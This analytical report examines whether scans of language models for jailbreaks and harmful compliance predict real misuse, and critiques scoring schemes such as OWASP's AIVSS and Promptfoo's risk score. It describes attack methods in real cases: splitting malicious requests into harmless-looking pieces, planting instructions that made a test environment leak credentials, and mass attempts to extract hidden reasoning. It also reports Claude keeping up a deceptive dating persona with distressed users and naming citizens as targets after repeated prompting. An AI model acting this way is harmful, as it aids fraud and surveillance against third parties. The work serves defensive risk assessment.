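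The calculation also leaves out the damage a break-in would cause. Suppose the first server holds patient records and a break-in would cost $1 million, while the second displays a cafeteria menu and a break-in would cost $1,000. If every exploitation in the calculation meant a successful break-in on that server, the expected loss would be about $95,000 for the first server and $510 for the second. It would make sense to fix the first server first, even though its probability of exploitation is lower. EPSS doesn't provide the cost of a break-in or the chance that an attack reaches a company's server and succeeds, so the company would have to estimate both.

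## Whether scanner findings correspond to real misuse of models

EPSS works because sensors around the world record attacks on software. An attack on a chatbot usually leaves traces only in the private logs of the company that runs the chatbot or hosts the model. Anyone checking scanner findings against real misuse therefore has to rely on what these companies publish and on a few public records that measure something slightly different.

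### What counts as exploitation

EPSS counts every attempt to exploit a flaw, including failed ones. The equivalent for a model would be to count every request for help with something harmful. A stricter count would include only the requests that the model fulfilled, and a still stricter one only those that led to harm.

The choice of definition matters for a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group then test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. The group's use of Claude is exploitation under the first two definitions, but perhaps not under the third.

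In another case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Claude complied thousands of times, but most of the articles Anthropic identified got little visible attention from real readers.

Nobody sees the whole chain from request to harm. The developer sees the request, but Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live. A social media company sees the posts but may not know which model wrote them, and a victim may not know that a model was involved. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees even the request. For example, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on a local model, so banning the consultant's account didn't affect it.

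### What each record leaves out

Developers' misuse reports describe real offenders in detail, but the developers choose the cases. Anthropic says it reports the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample isn't random either.

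A developer also counts only the misuse that its classifiers and investigators detect. Among the 832 accounts, the share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think offenders became more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Incident databases draw on more sources and include failures without an attacker, such as a chatbot's false claim that costs someone money. But they contain only incidents that someone noticed and made public. A company that blocks an attack or quietly compensates a victim has little reason to disclose it.

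CVEs for products built on models are easier to check, because the sensors and catalogs that cover other software also cover them. For example, CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building applications on language models, let attackers run their own code, and Claw Times lists it as exploited in the wild. But the flaw was in the software around the model, so a scan of the model's answers would not have found it, and fixing it doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

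Public forums, a fourth source, show which jailbreaks people share. The DAN prompts that garak uses belong to a style that spread this way. Forums don't show who copied a prompt or why, and many people probably try jailbreaks out of curiosity. Someone who depends on a jailbreak for fraud has good reason to keep it secret, since developers can train their models against anything posted in public.

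### Misuse that needed no jailbreak

Most harmful-request probes ask for something the model should obviously refuse, but many offenders avoid such requests. In one of the largest cases in Anthropic's report, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users.

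The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. No single exchange revealed the fraud. A detector that checked only one answer would probably have passed it, which would have been correct under most policies.

A scanner could have tested for one part of the failure. In a few exchanges, users told the persona that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In its reasoning, Claude recognized the harm, but it continued the role-play. A tester could write a probe in which a lonely, ill user confides in a paid persona, and a detector that checks whether the model stops the role-play.

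Other offenders asked models only for routine office work. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes, as part of a scheme to get around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane. The people behind an influence operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and also had ChatGPT extract usernames and format data for worksheets. Scammers described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used it to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's.

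These requests fit a pattern reported in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), in which offenders mostly added AI to work they were already doing. A model that refused every AdvBench prompt could still have helped with nearly all of that work. Refusing to format worksheets would not be sensible, so developers have to look for patterns across a whole account, which a scan of single answers can't measure.

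Some offenders asked for forbidden things and then found a way around the refusal. An Iranian user asked Claude directly for help with malware and phishing, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces spread over several sessions. A scan that used only direct requests could have reported a failure rate of about 10% and missed the more effective method.

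Users also sometimes keep asking after a model refuses. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. In a case from Anthropic, Claude refused to write a weekly report for a user linked to China's police, but after more prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

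### Misuse that resembles a scan

Scanners cover some real misuse. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and both PyRIT and garak test for malicious code. All 832 accounts had violated Anthropic's rules on cyber activity, so the 67% doesn't apply to misuse in general.

Attackers have also used prompt injection, another standard scanner category, against real companies. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company that sells AI products, and the system revealed its credentials, including keys to several developers' models. The criminal then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in about four days. A scan of the whole test environment might have found this weakness, but a scan of the model alone could at most have shown that the model sometimes follows planted instructions,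 because the damage depended on which credentials the environment held.

An AI lab that wanted to train its own model on Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides from users, ran something very close to a scan. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal the reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A scanner would have reported a low attack success rate for those requests, but the lab needed only a few working techniques because it could keep reusing them until Anthropic noticed.

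The case supports using scanners to find individual failures. If Anthropic had sent the same 12,000 requests first, it could have blocked the techniques that worked before anyone used them.

### Testing whether scans predict misuse

To test whether models that look safer in scans are misused less, researchers would need scan results from before the misuse, a count of misuse for each model, and an estimate of how many people tried to misuse it. Suppose model A fulfills 2% of harmful requests and receives a million of them a year, while model B fulfills 10% and receives 10,000. Model A gives 20,000 harmful answers and model B gives 1,000. The scan correctly showed that an attempt on B is five times as likely to succeed, but A has 20 times as many incidents because it receives 100 times as many harmful requests.

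Comparing models by published misuse cases would be even less fair, because a developer that investigates misuse thoroughly and publishes its findings would appear to have a more dangerous model than one that never investigates.

The sample would also be small. With 15 models, as in Conley and Chang's ranking, the correlation between scan results and misuse would have to be above about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This threshold assumes the models are independent, but models from the same developer are likely to share training methods and safeguards.

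Offenders also switch between models. They may use different models at different stages of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers had built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse.

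According to Anthropic, employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu similarly chose models whose safeguards they considered weaker. Zhipu had tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model by collecting the model's answers, but gave up when the safeguards made the answers less useful. The employees then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

Both cases suggest that resistance to misuse affects which model offenders choose, so a good scan of the finished products might well predict where misuse happens. It could still mislead readers about how much a stricter model reduces misuse overall. If every offender who is refused switches to another model, the stricter model has fewer incidents but the total stays the same.

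A developer could avoid several of these problems by comparing attack techniques within its own logs. It could scan its model, rank the techniques by success rate, and check which ones appeared most often in harmful conversations over the next six months. It would need to sample conversations at random, because those its classifier had flagged would contain too many of the techniques the classifier already recognizes.

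Guru and colleagues studied a related question using real offenders rather than scans. They sorted 13,873 recorded actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the offender posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it explains about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. The account with the highest possible score, which belonged to a spy operation against several governments, used 30, but several low-risk accounts used more. The spies stood out because they had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out much of the attack by itself.

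The type of technique was somewhat more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network) scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A plain count treats lateral movement the same as writing a phishing email.

The score is Anthropic's judgment of how worrying an account is, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The weak correlation therefore shows that the number of techniques is a poor guide to that judgment, but it doesn't show how the number of techniques or the score relates to harm.

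### OWASP's votes and incidents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, says it tested the views of hundreds of experts against thousands of real incidents for its 2026 list of the ten biggest risks in applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on expert judgment alone.

The OWASP project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. In the final ranking, the experts' vote counts for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP chose these weights so that one unusual year of data wouldn't override the experts, but a large gap between votes and incidents could still move a risk up or down.

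| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | How votes and incidents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (too many tools, permissions or freedom to act) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

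Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP explains the gap for prompt injection by arguing that security teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach public databases. This is plausible, and CVSS may look worse than it is for the same reason, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection. Counting blocked attempts as well as successful attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

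The gap for misinformation is harder to dismiss. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a serious flaw that a coding assistant reported but that doesn't exist. No attacker is involved, and a jailbreak success rate doesn't measure how often this happens. Scanners have some probes for false statements, but garak's detectors for them did very badly in Erez and colleagues' test.

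It is also unclear how OWASP applied the weights. If it had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower by incidents. A risk ranked second on both lists would have scored 2 and finished ahead of it. Invicti says the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second overall, so OWASP probably combined something other than plain ranks.

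Some of the 6,639 "incidents" may not be attacks or accidents, because a vulnerability database lists flaws that researchers have found, including many that no attacker has used. The classifiers that sorted the incidents can also make mistakes, just as a scanner's detectors can. OWASP ranks risks across all applications, so its comparison can't show whether a scan of one model predicts what will happen to that model.

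### When a compliant answer doesn't help

A model may answer a harmful request without giving the person who sent it any real help. StrongREJECT, the 2024 grading method that Nguyen and colleagues used, addresses part of this problem by giving credit only for specific and convincing answers. But grading the text alone can't show whether convincing instructions work.

Finding out whether scanner findings correspond to real misuse requires people to try using the models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 had ordinary internet access. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The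 trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the inventory included materials they didn't need. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many people would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

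| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture was close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

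The result for the core tasks is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because few people in either group finished them. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed about 13 for a significant result, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined all the tasks. With it, they estimated that access to AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. AI probably helped people get further through the tasks, even if it rarely helped them finish.

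In the chat logs, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave the wrong sequences and chemicals for assembling DNA. These errors may explain why the help was limited. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A wrong DNA sequence can look as specific and convincing as a correct one, so even a strict rubric could count it as useful help.

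The trial measured how having a model available affected beginners, and did not measure the effect of a jailbreak. Someone with training and a laboratory may benefit from very different answers. In one of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an unauthorized reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The application described access to a high-security laboratory. Anthropic's classifier didn't block the work, partly because the research focused on making a virus less dangerous.

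In two other cases, researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended. The classifier is meant to keep beginners from making known biological weapons, and the same research can lead to new painkillers. A scanner that marked every answer about toxin design as a failure would be applying a different policy from the developer's.

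The models have also become much more capable since the trial. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can't say the same about its current ones. There has been a similar change in cybersecurity. In October 2025, OpenAI had seen no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that a group in China had used Claude in an automated process that found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month.

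## How findings about models could be ranked by expected harm

Companies have to decide which findings to fix first without waiting for better misuse records. Most available scores draw on CVSS and mainly rate severity. A ranking by expected harm would weight likelihood and severity equally, so a minor failure that people exploit every day could rank above a severe one that almost nobody manages to exploit.

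### Software scores applied to attacks on models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied four existing systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoned training data. The systems were CVSS, SSVC, DREAD (which rates five properties such as damage and reproducibility) and the OWASP Risk Rating (which multiplies a likelihood rating by an impact rating).

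Three language models scored the attacks, and the researchers averaged their ratings and questioned them about answers that seemed mistaken. Many of the scoring systems' questions got nearly the same answer for every attack. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks came over a network, and in SSVC, 53 had a proof of concept. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models because they barely distinguish one attack from another.

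That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If the attacks are about equally dangerous, they should get similar scores, and a system that assigned scores at random would also spread them out. The attacks came mostly from research papers, which usually demonstrate that an attack works, so it isn't surprising that nearly all had a proof of concept. Only a comparison with real attacks could show whether the scores are accurate.

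The ratings are also doubtful. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, the researchers asked for distinct evaluations and it changed three ratings, so some of the variation exists only because of that request. In a check on nine CVEs with published ratings, the models' CVSS answers matched completely for seven, but their SSVC answers matched for only one. The models may have memorized the CVSS answers from their training data.

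### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AIVSS is a severity score for flaws in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or databases. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The score starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

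AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten properties of the agent, such as whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

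In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The factor sum is 6.5, someone has demonstrated the exploit, and there are no protections:

- Uplift: (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS: (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1

The flaw therefore moves from Low to High. It would score 4.7 (Medium) if the assistant had strong protections or the exploit were only theoretical. OWASP says that when most of a score comes from the uplift, a company should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on patching the flaw.

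The formula pushes nearly every score toward the top of the scale. OWASP works through ten examples with CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10, and seven of the ten are Critical. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so a company with all ten flaws would have seven equal first priorities. Apart from ties, the uplift reverses the order of only one pair of flaws.

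OWASP also warns that the scores only give an order and should not be averaged, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't mean the same as the step from 9 to 10. But the formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores and ratings as if the steps on each scale were equal.

Version 0.8 has no decision tree, but OWASP is separately developing one, based on SSVC, to turn the severity bands into decisions. One of the inputs in a draft from CERT/CC is an "Agentic Impact Level", which the draft recommends working out from several smaller tables. The level is Critical if a compromise would threaten public safety, critical infrastructure or the survival of the whole organization. The assistant that gives inaccurate results would rate far lower in most companies, but it could be Critical in a hospital. The tree therefore accounts for where the agent is used, which the ten properties mostly leave out.

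### Promptfoo's risk score

Promptfoo's score uses the attack success rate directly. According to Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring*, it adds up four parts, and *r* below is the success rate:

- Impact is between 1 and 4 points, depending on the type of failure.
- Exploitability is 1.5 + 2.5*r*, or zero if no attack succeeded.
- The human factor is up to 1.5 points for attacks that people can carry out by hand, multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2*r*.
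- Simple attacks add another 0.1 + 0.4*r*.

If a simple attack gets a model to produce self-harm content in two of ten attempts, the score is 4 + 2 + 1.26 + 0.18 = 7.44, which is High. The score would be 10 if the attack worked every time and 6.83 if it worked one time in a hundred, so a hundredfold increase in the success rate raises the score by less than half. Because the parts are added, a high impact makes up for a very low success rate.

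The first successful attack affects the score most, adding at least 1.5 points however many other attempts fail. That success may be a false positive. A model, gpt-5 by default, decides which answers fail the test, according to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*.

To score a whole system, Promptfoo takes the highest individual score and adds 0.5 points for each further critical vulnerability and 0.25 for each further high-severity one. Ten high-severity vulnerabilities that each score 7.44 give a total of 9.69, which is Critical. A scan that reported one weakness under ten names would produce the same total, so duplicates can inflate this score just as they inflate counts.

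Neither OWASP nor Promptfoo reports testing its score against real attacks. OWASP calls its lowest mitigation factor provisional and plans to adjust it when companies report how well their protections work. Promptfoo says that its method follows CVSS principles. This makes the score familiar to security staff, but it isn't evidence that the score works, because CVSS itself predicted attacks poorly.

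### Severity times likelihood

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that safety tests ignore how hard it is to act on a model's answer. They define

Expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the answer

The probability falls as the "execution cost" rises. This score reflects the expertise, equipment and time someone needs, as well as legal obstacles. An act that almost anyone could carry out, such as sending a threatening message, scores 1. Creating malware with existing tools scores 3, and developing a biological weapon scores 5. Severity is also scored from 1 to 5, and harmless requests score 0 on both scales.

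A language model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned the labels. On 115 prompts that people had also labelled for cost, its label matched theirs 68% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The comparison did not cover severity.

Chen and colleagues first looked at what people ask for in two large public collections of chats, where the harmful requests had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13. The average across four well-known sets of test prompts, including AdvBench and HarmBench, was about 1.5 times as high. Compared with these chats, the tests therefore contain too many requests that few people could act on.

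Chen and colleagues then checked which requests a gpt-oss model answered. Among requests with a severity of 3, the attack success rate fell steadily from 6.9% at a cost rating of 1 to zero at a cost rating of 5. The model was most likely to help with the requests that were easiest to carry out, a pattern they call inverse risk calibration. They argue that if two harms are equally severe, a model should be stricter about the easier one.

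The argument is sound, but the labels may not separate severity from cost. When rating severity, the labelling model is told to consider how much expertise the user needs and how easily the information can be found elsewhere, which is close to what cost measures. Severity 3 is also a wide category that includes both advanced hacking and help with chemical weapons. A model may refuse the costlier requests more often because they are more harmful.

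It is even less clear how to turn the labels into expected harm. The experiments use the cost levels without converting them into probabilities, and the choice of conversion can change the ranking. For example, one request might have severity 2 and cost 1, and another severity 3 and cost 2. If the probability is 100% at cost 1 and falls by 20 percentage points with each level, the expected harms are 2 and 2.4, so the second request is worse. If the probability halves with each level instead, they are 2 and 1.5, so the first is worse.

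Multiplying by the severity level is even harder to defend. Level 2 includes harassment and common scams, and level 5 includes threats to the survival of humanity, yet under the formula level 5 is only 2.5 times as bad as level 2. A usable measure needs severity in units that can be multiplied, such as money lost or people hurt, even if the estimates are rough.

Expected harm, as Chen and colleagues define it, also describes a single answer. It leaves out how often people ask for that answer and how often the model gives it, so a ranking of findings needs to add both frequencies.

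### What an attack costs and what the answer is worth

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* measures the attacker's effort as the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. In one of Irregular's hacking tests, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224. Another test had a higher success rate, 4.16%, but each attempt cost $40.18 and a success cost $965. The second attack would look more dangerous if the two were ranked by success rate alone.

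If every attempt fails, the tester can still estimate a minimum cost per success. After *n* failures, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the expected cost per success is probably more than a third of what the tester spent. That minimum is about $3,300 if the tester spent $10,000, but only 67 cents if the tester spent $2. This assumes that attempts are independent and that real attackers have no better method.

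Irregular says the measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It suits a spy agency less well, because one failed attempt may alert the target. Prices also fall, so a test that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year.

Evaluators should measure the resources needed to jailbreak a model separately for each kind of harm. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that the computation needed for a jailbreak varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm within the same model. A single figure for each model, as in FAR.AI's ranking, would not show this variation.

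Even when we know how much effort an attack takes, we still need to estimate how many people will attempt it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how much such obstacles discourage misuse. This second step requires assumptions about people's motives and persistence, and a scan provides no evidence about either.

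An attacker who puts in the effort to jailbreak a model may still get a bad answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* tested this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as math, then jailbreaking them and checking their answers. The jailbroken models were less accurate, by 92% in the worst case. It is unknown whether instructions for making a weapon would get worse to the same degree, and checking them directly would be dangerous.

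The measured success rate of an attack can be higher or lower than the share of answers judged useful. On plain AdvBench requests to a small Llama model, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 27.5% but judged only 5% of the answers useful. On HarmBench requests, the success rate was zero, yet they judged 36% of the answers useful. At least one of the detectors must have been badly wrong on the HarmBench requests, so anyone ranking findings needs to check either number before using it.

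### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model that answers a thousand test requests safely may still fail when it receives a million. Feng and colleagues' method forecasts what happens when someone repeats the same requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues make forecasts for new requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

A tester can estimate how likely each request is to produce a particular harmful behavior, even when that probability is tiny. A model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the tester can calculate the probability of an answer chosen in advance without waiting for it to appear. The highest probability in a set of requests tends to rise predictably as the set grows.

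Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will have a chance of one in 100. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to about a thousand times as many requests as were tested.

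The forecast depends on later requests resembling the test requests. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident, but less so for attackers, who deliberately look for the worst request and may find it early.

### Five findings at the garden center

Suppose the garden center's chatbot can now look up orders and issue refunds. A scan tests five goals, with 500 answers for each, and finds failures for all of them. The formula for expected harm per year is

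people who want to try × share willing to make the effort × chance of success × share of successes in which the answer makes the harm possible × loss each time

The first term is exposure, and the last is severity. The fourth term should count only harm that wouldn't have happened without the chatbot, since a library book may give the same information. All the numbers are invented. The chance of success over ten tries is calculated from the share of answers that failed, assuming the tries are independent.

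| Finding | Failed answers | People a year | Effort (share willing) | Success in ten tries | Answer makes harm possible | Loss each time | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults customers | 100 | 2,000 | 5 minutes (50%) | 89% | 100% | $1 | $890 |
| Reveals a new plant | 50 | 50 | 10 minutes (80%) | 65% | 50% | $500 | $6,500 |
| Gives out a customer's address | 30 | 100 | 1 hour (20%) | 46% | 50% | $2,000 | $9,200 |
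| Refunds plants that did arrive | 20 | 1,000 | 10 minutes (50%) | 34% | 100% | $100 | $17,000 |
| Explains how to poison someone | 10 | 10 | 20 hours (10%) | 18% | 0.1% | $10 million | $1,800 |

For refunds, half of the 1,000 people make the effort. About 34% of those 500 succeed, so the garden center pays 170 false refunds of $100 each.

The three ways of ranking give three different orders:

| Rank | By failed answers | By severity | By expected harm |
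|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insults | Poison | Refunds |
| 2 | New plant | Address | Address |
| 3 | Address | New plant | New plant |
| 4 | Refunds | Refunds | Poison |
| 5 | Poison | Insults | Insults |

Refunds come fourth by count and by severity but first by expected harm, because many people would try to get one and the chatbot does the whole task for them. If the garden center can fix only two problems, fixing the top two by expected harm would address 74% of the total estimated harm, compared with 31% for the top two by severity and 21% for the top two by count. This comparison is circular, however, because it uses the same invented numbers to rank the problems and to judge the ranking.

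The least certain input is how often the poison instructions would make a killing possible. If the share is 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected harm rises to $18,000 and the poison finding moves from fourth place to first. It overtakes the refund finding at about 0.94%. Nobody at a garden center could know whether the true share is above or below that, so an honest report would give both rankings and explain that they differ because of this input.

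By contrast, insults stay last unless their expected harm doubles, even though they produce the most failed answers. The garden center can safely postpone fixing the insults without settling the question about poison.

The order of fixes should also depend on how much work each one takes, which the ranking leaves out. A rule against discussing poisons may take ten minutes to write, while safer refunds may require weeks of work on the payment system. The garden center should then write the rule first, whichever share is right.

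### How to test a ranking

A developer that hosts a model could replace many of the invented numbers with data from its own logs. To test the resulting ranking, it would have to make predictions that can turn out wrong, such as the probability that at least 100 people will use a given technique for fraud within the next 90 days.

The developer should give its predictions to an outside organization before the 90 days begin, along with the versions of the scanner and scoring model. Otherwise it could change a prediction afterwards or publish only the accurate ones.

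Companies need a common definition of misuse, with separate labels for attempts, harmful answers and known harm. The people assigning the labels shouldn't see the predictions of harm. Companies could share the labels and the names of techniques without sharing private conversations. This would also help them notice offenders who switch models.

A random sample of conversations would contain very little misuse, so the developer can combine one with a sample of conversations that its classifier has flagged. Suppose it has 10 million conversations and the classifier has flagged 10,000. Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged conversations and find 600 cases of misuse, which suggests about 3,000 among all those flagged. They also read 20,000 of the unflagged conversations, or about one in 500, and find three cases, which suggests about 1,500 more. The second estimate is very rough because it rests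 on only three cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 4,400.

A developer who builds a model on records from January to June should test it on records from July to September. The developer should report results separately for techniques that appeared after June, because familiar techniques are easier to predict, as in the EPSS test.

If the model is well calibrated and gives 200 techniques a 10% probability of misuse, people should misuse about 20 of them. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 28 if the techniques are independent. A result of 60 would show that the probabilities were much too low, even if the model ranked the techniques correctly.

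The developer should calculate coverage and efficiency as for EPSS, but with misused techniques in place of exploited flaws. It should compare the results with those from ranking by count, by severity and by last quarter's misuse, selecting the same number of techniques each time. If ranking by last quarter's misuse predicts misuse just as well, the extra inputs don't improve the ranking.

Fixes complicate the test, as they do for CVSS, because predictions about the top-ranked techniques will look like false alarms if the developer blocks those techniques. Predicting attempts instead of successes avoids much of this problem, since blocked requests still appear in the log. Some attackers will stop trying once they notice a fix, so the developer should also record when it made each fix.

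Even a good result would validate only part of the score, because logs usually don't show whether the answer helped or how much damage followed. Those two inputs need separate evidence, such as laboratory trials, fraud losses and reports from victims. Each input should be checked separately because errors can cancel out. If a score assumes twice the real number of attackers and half the real damage per attacker, the total will be right, but it will become wrong when only one of those errors changes.

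### When attackers adapt

Attackers may abandon a technique as soon as developers start blocking it, which would make a ranking based on last quarter's attacks out of date. They could also read a published ranking and choose techniques ranked near the bottom. OWASP expects attackers to move fast, since many attacks on agents are plain text and AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. It therefore treats a demonstrated exploit as almost equivalent to an active attack.

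The inputs to the ranking change at different speeds. A new jailbreak can change the chance of success and the effort an attack takes overnight, while the number of people who want false refunds and the price of a plant change slowly. Scanners work well for updating the fast inputs because a developer can repeat a scan every day. The developer can then measure how quickly the predictions lose accuracy and recalculate them before they become useless. Keeping the detailed ranking private would make it harder for attackers to exploit.

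### Catastrophes without records

Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem for the method. In the first version of the example, the poison finding leads to one death about every 5,600 years, a rate no garden center can check. If a thousand similar businesses shared their records, they would expect one death about every six years, which is still too few to calibrate a model.

A developer can gather evidence on each step, such as how many people ask and how many could follow the instructions. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes a metric for the real-world risk from beginners using models, particularly in biosecurity. But multiplying average probabilities can underestimate the danger. Someone willing to spend 20 hours on a poison is probably also better than average at making it, so the developer should estimate how many people would find the answer useful among those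 willing to put in that effort, not among everyone who asks.

The average also hides how severe a rare harm can be. The garden center's expected loss from poisonings is $1,800 a year, but in almost every year nothing will happen, and in one year somebody will die. It makes sense to keep such findings off the common list and have an expert review every one above a certain severity, whatever its estimated probability. This takes little time if there are few of them, and no finding ends up at the bottom of the list because someone misjudged a tiny probability.

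### When developers optimize the score

When a product needs a low enough score to launch, its developers have a reason to lower the score without making the product safer. For example, Promptfoo suggests blocking releases that score above 7.0, and it lets enterprise customers change the severity of each type of vulnerability. Customers can have legitimate reasons to change a severity, but lowering one is also the easiest way to get a release under the threshold.

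AIVSS has a similar weakness. OWASP's example of an agent that attackers trick into infecting internal systems scores 9.9, but it drops to 6.6 if the assessor decides that the protections are strong. No flaw with strong protections can score above 6.7, so that judgment alone keeps any flaw from being rated above Medium. OWASP requires the protections to be validated, but the score is the same whether or not this was done properly.

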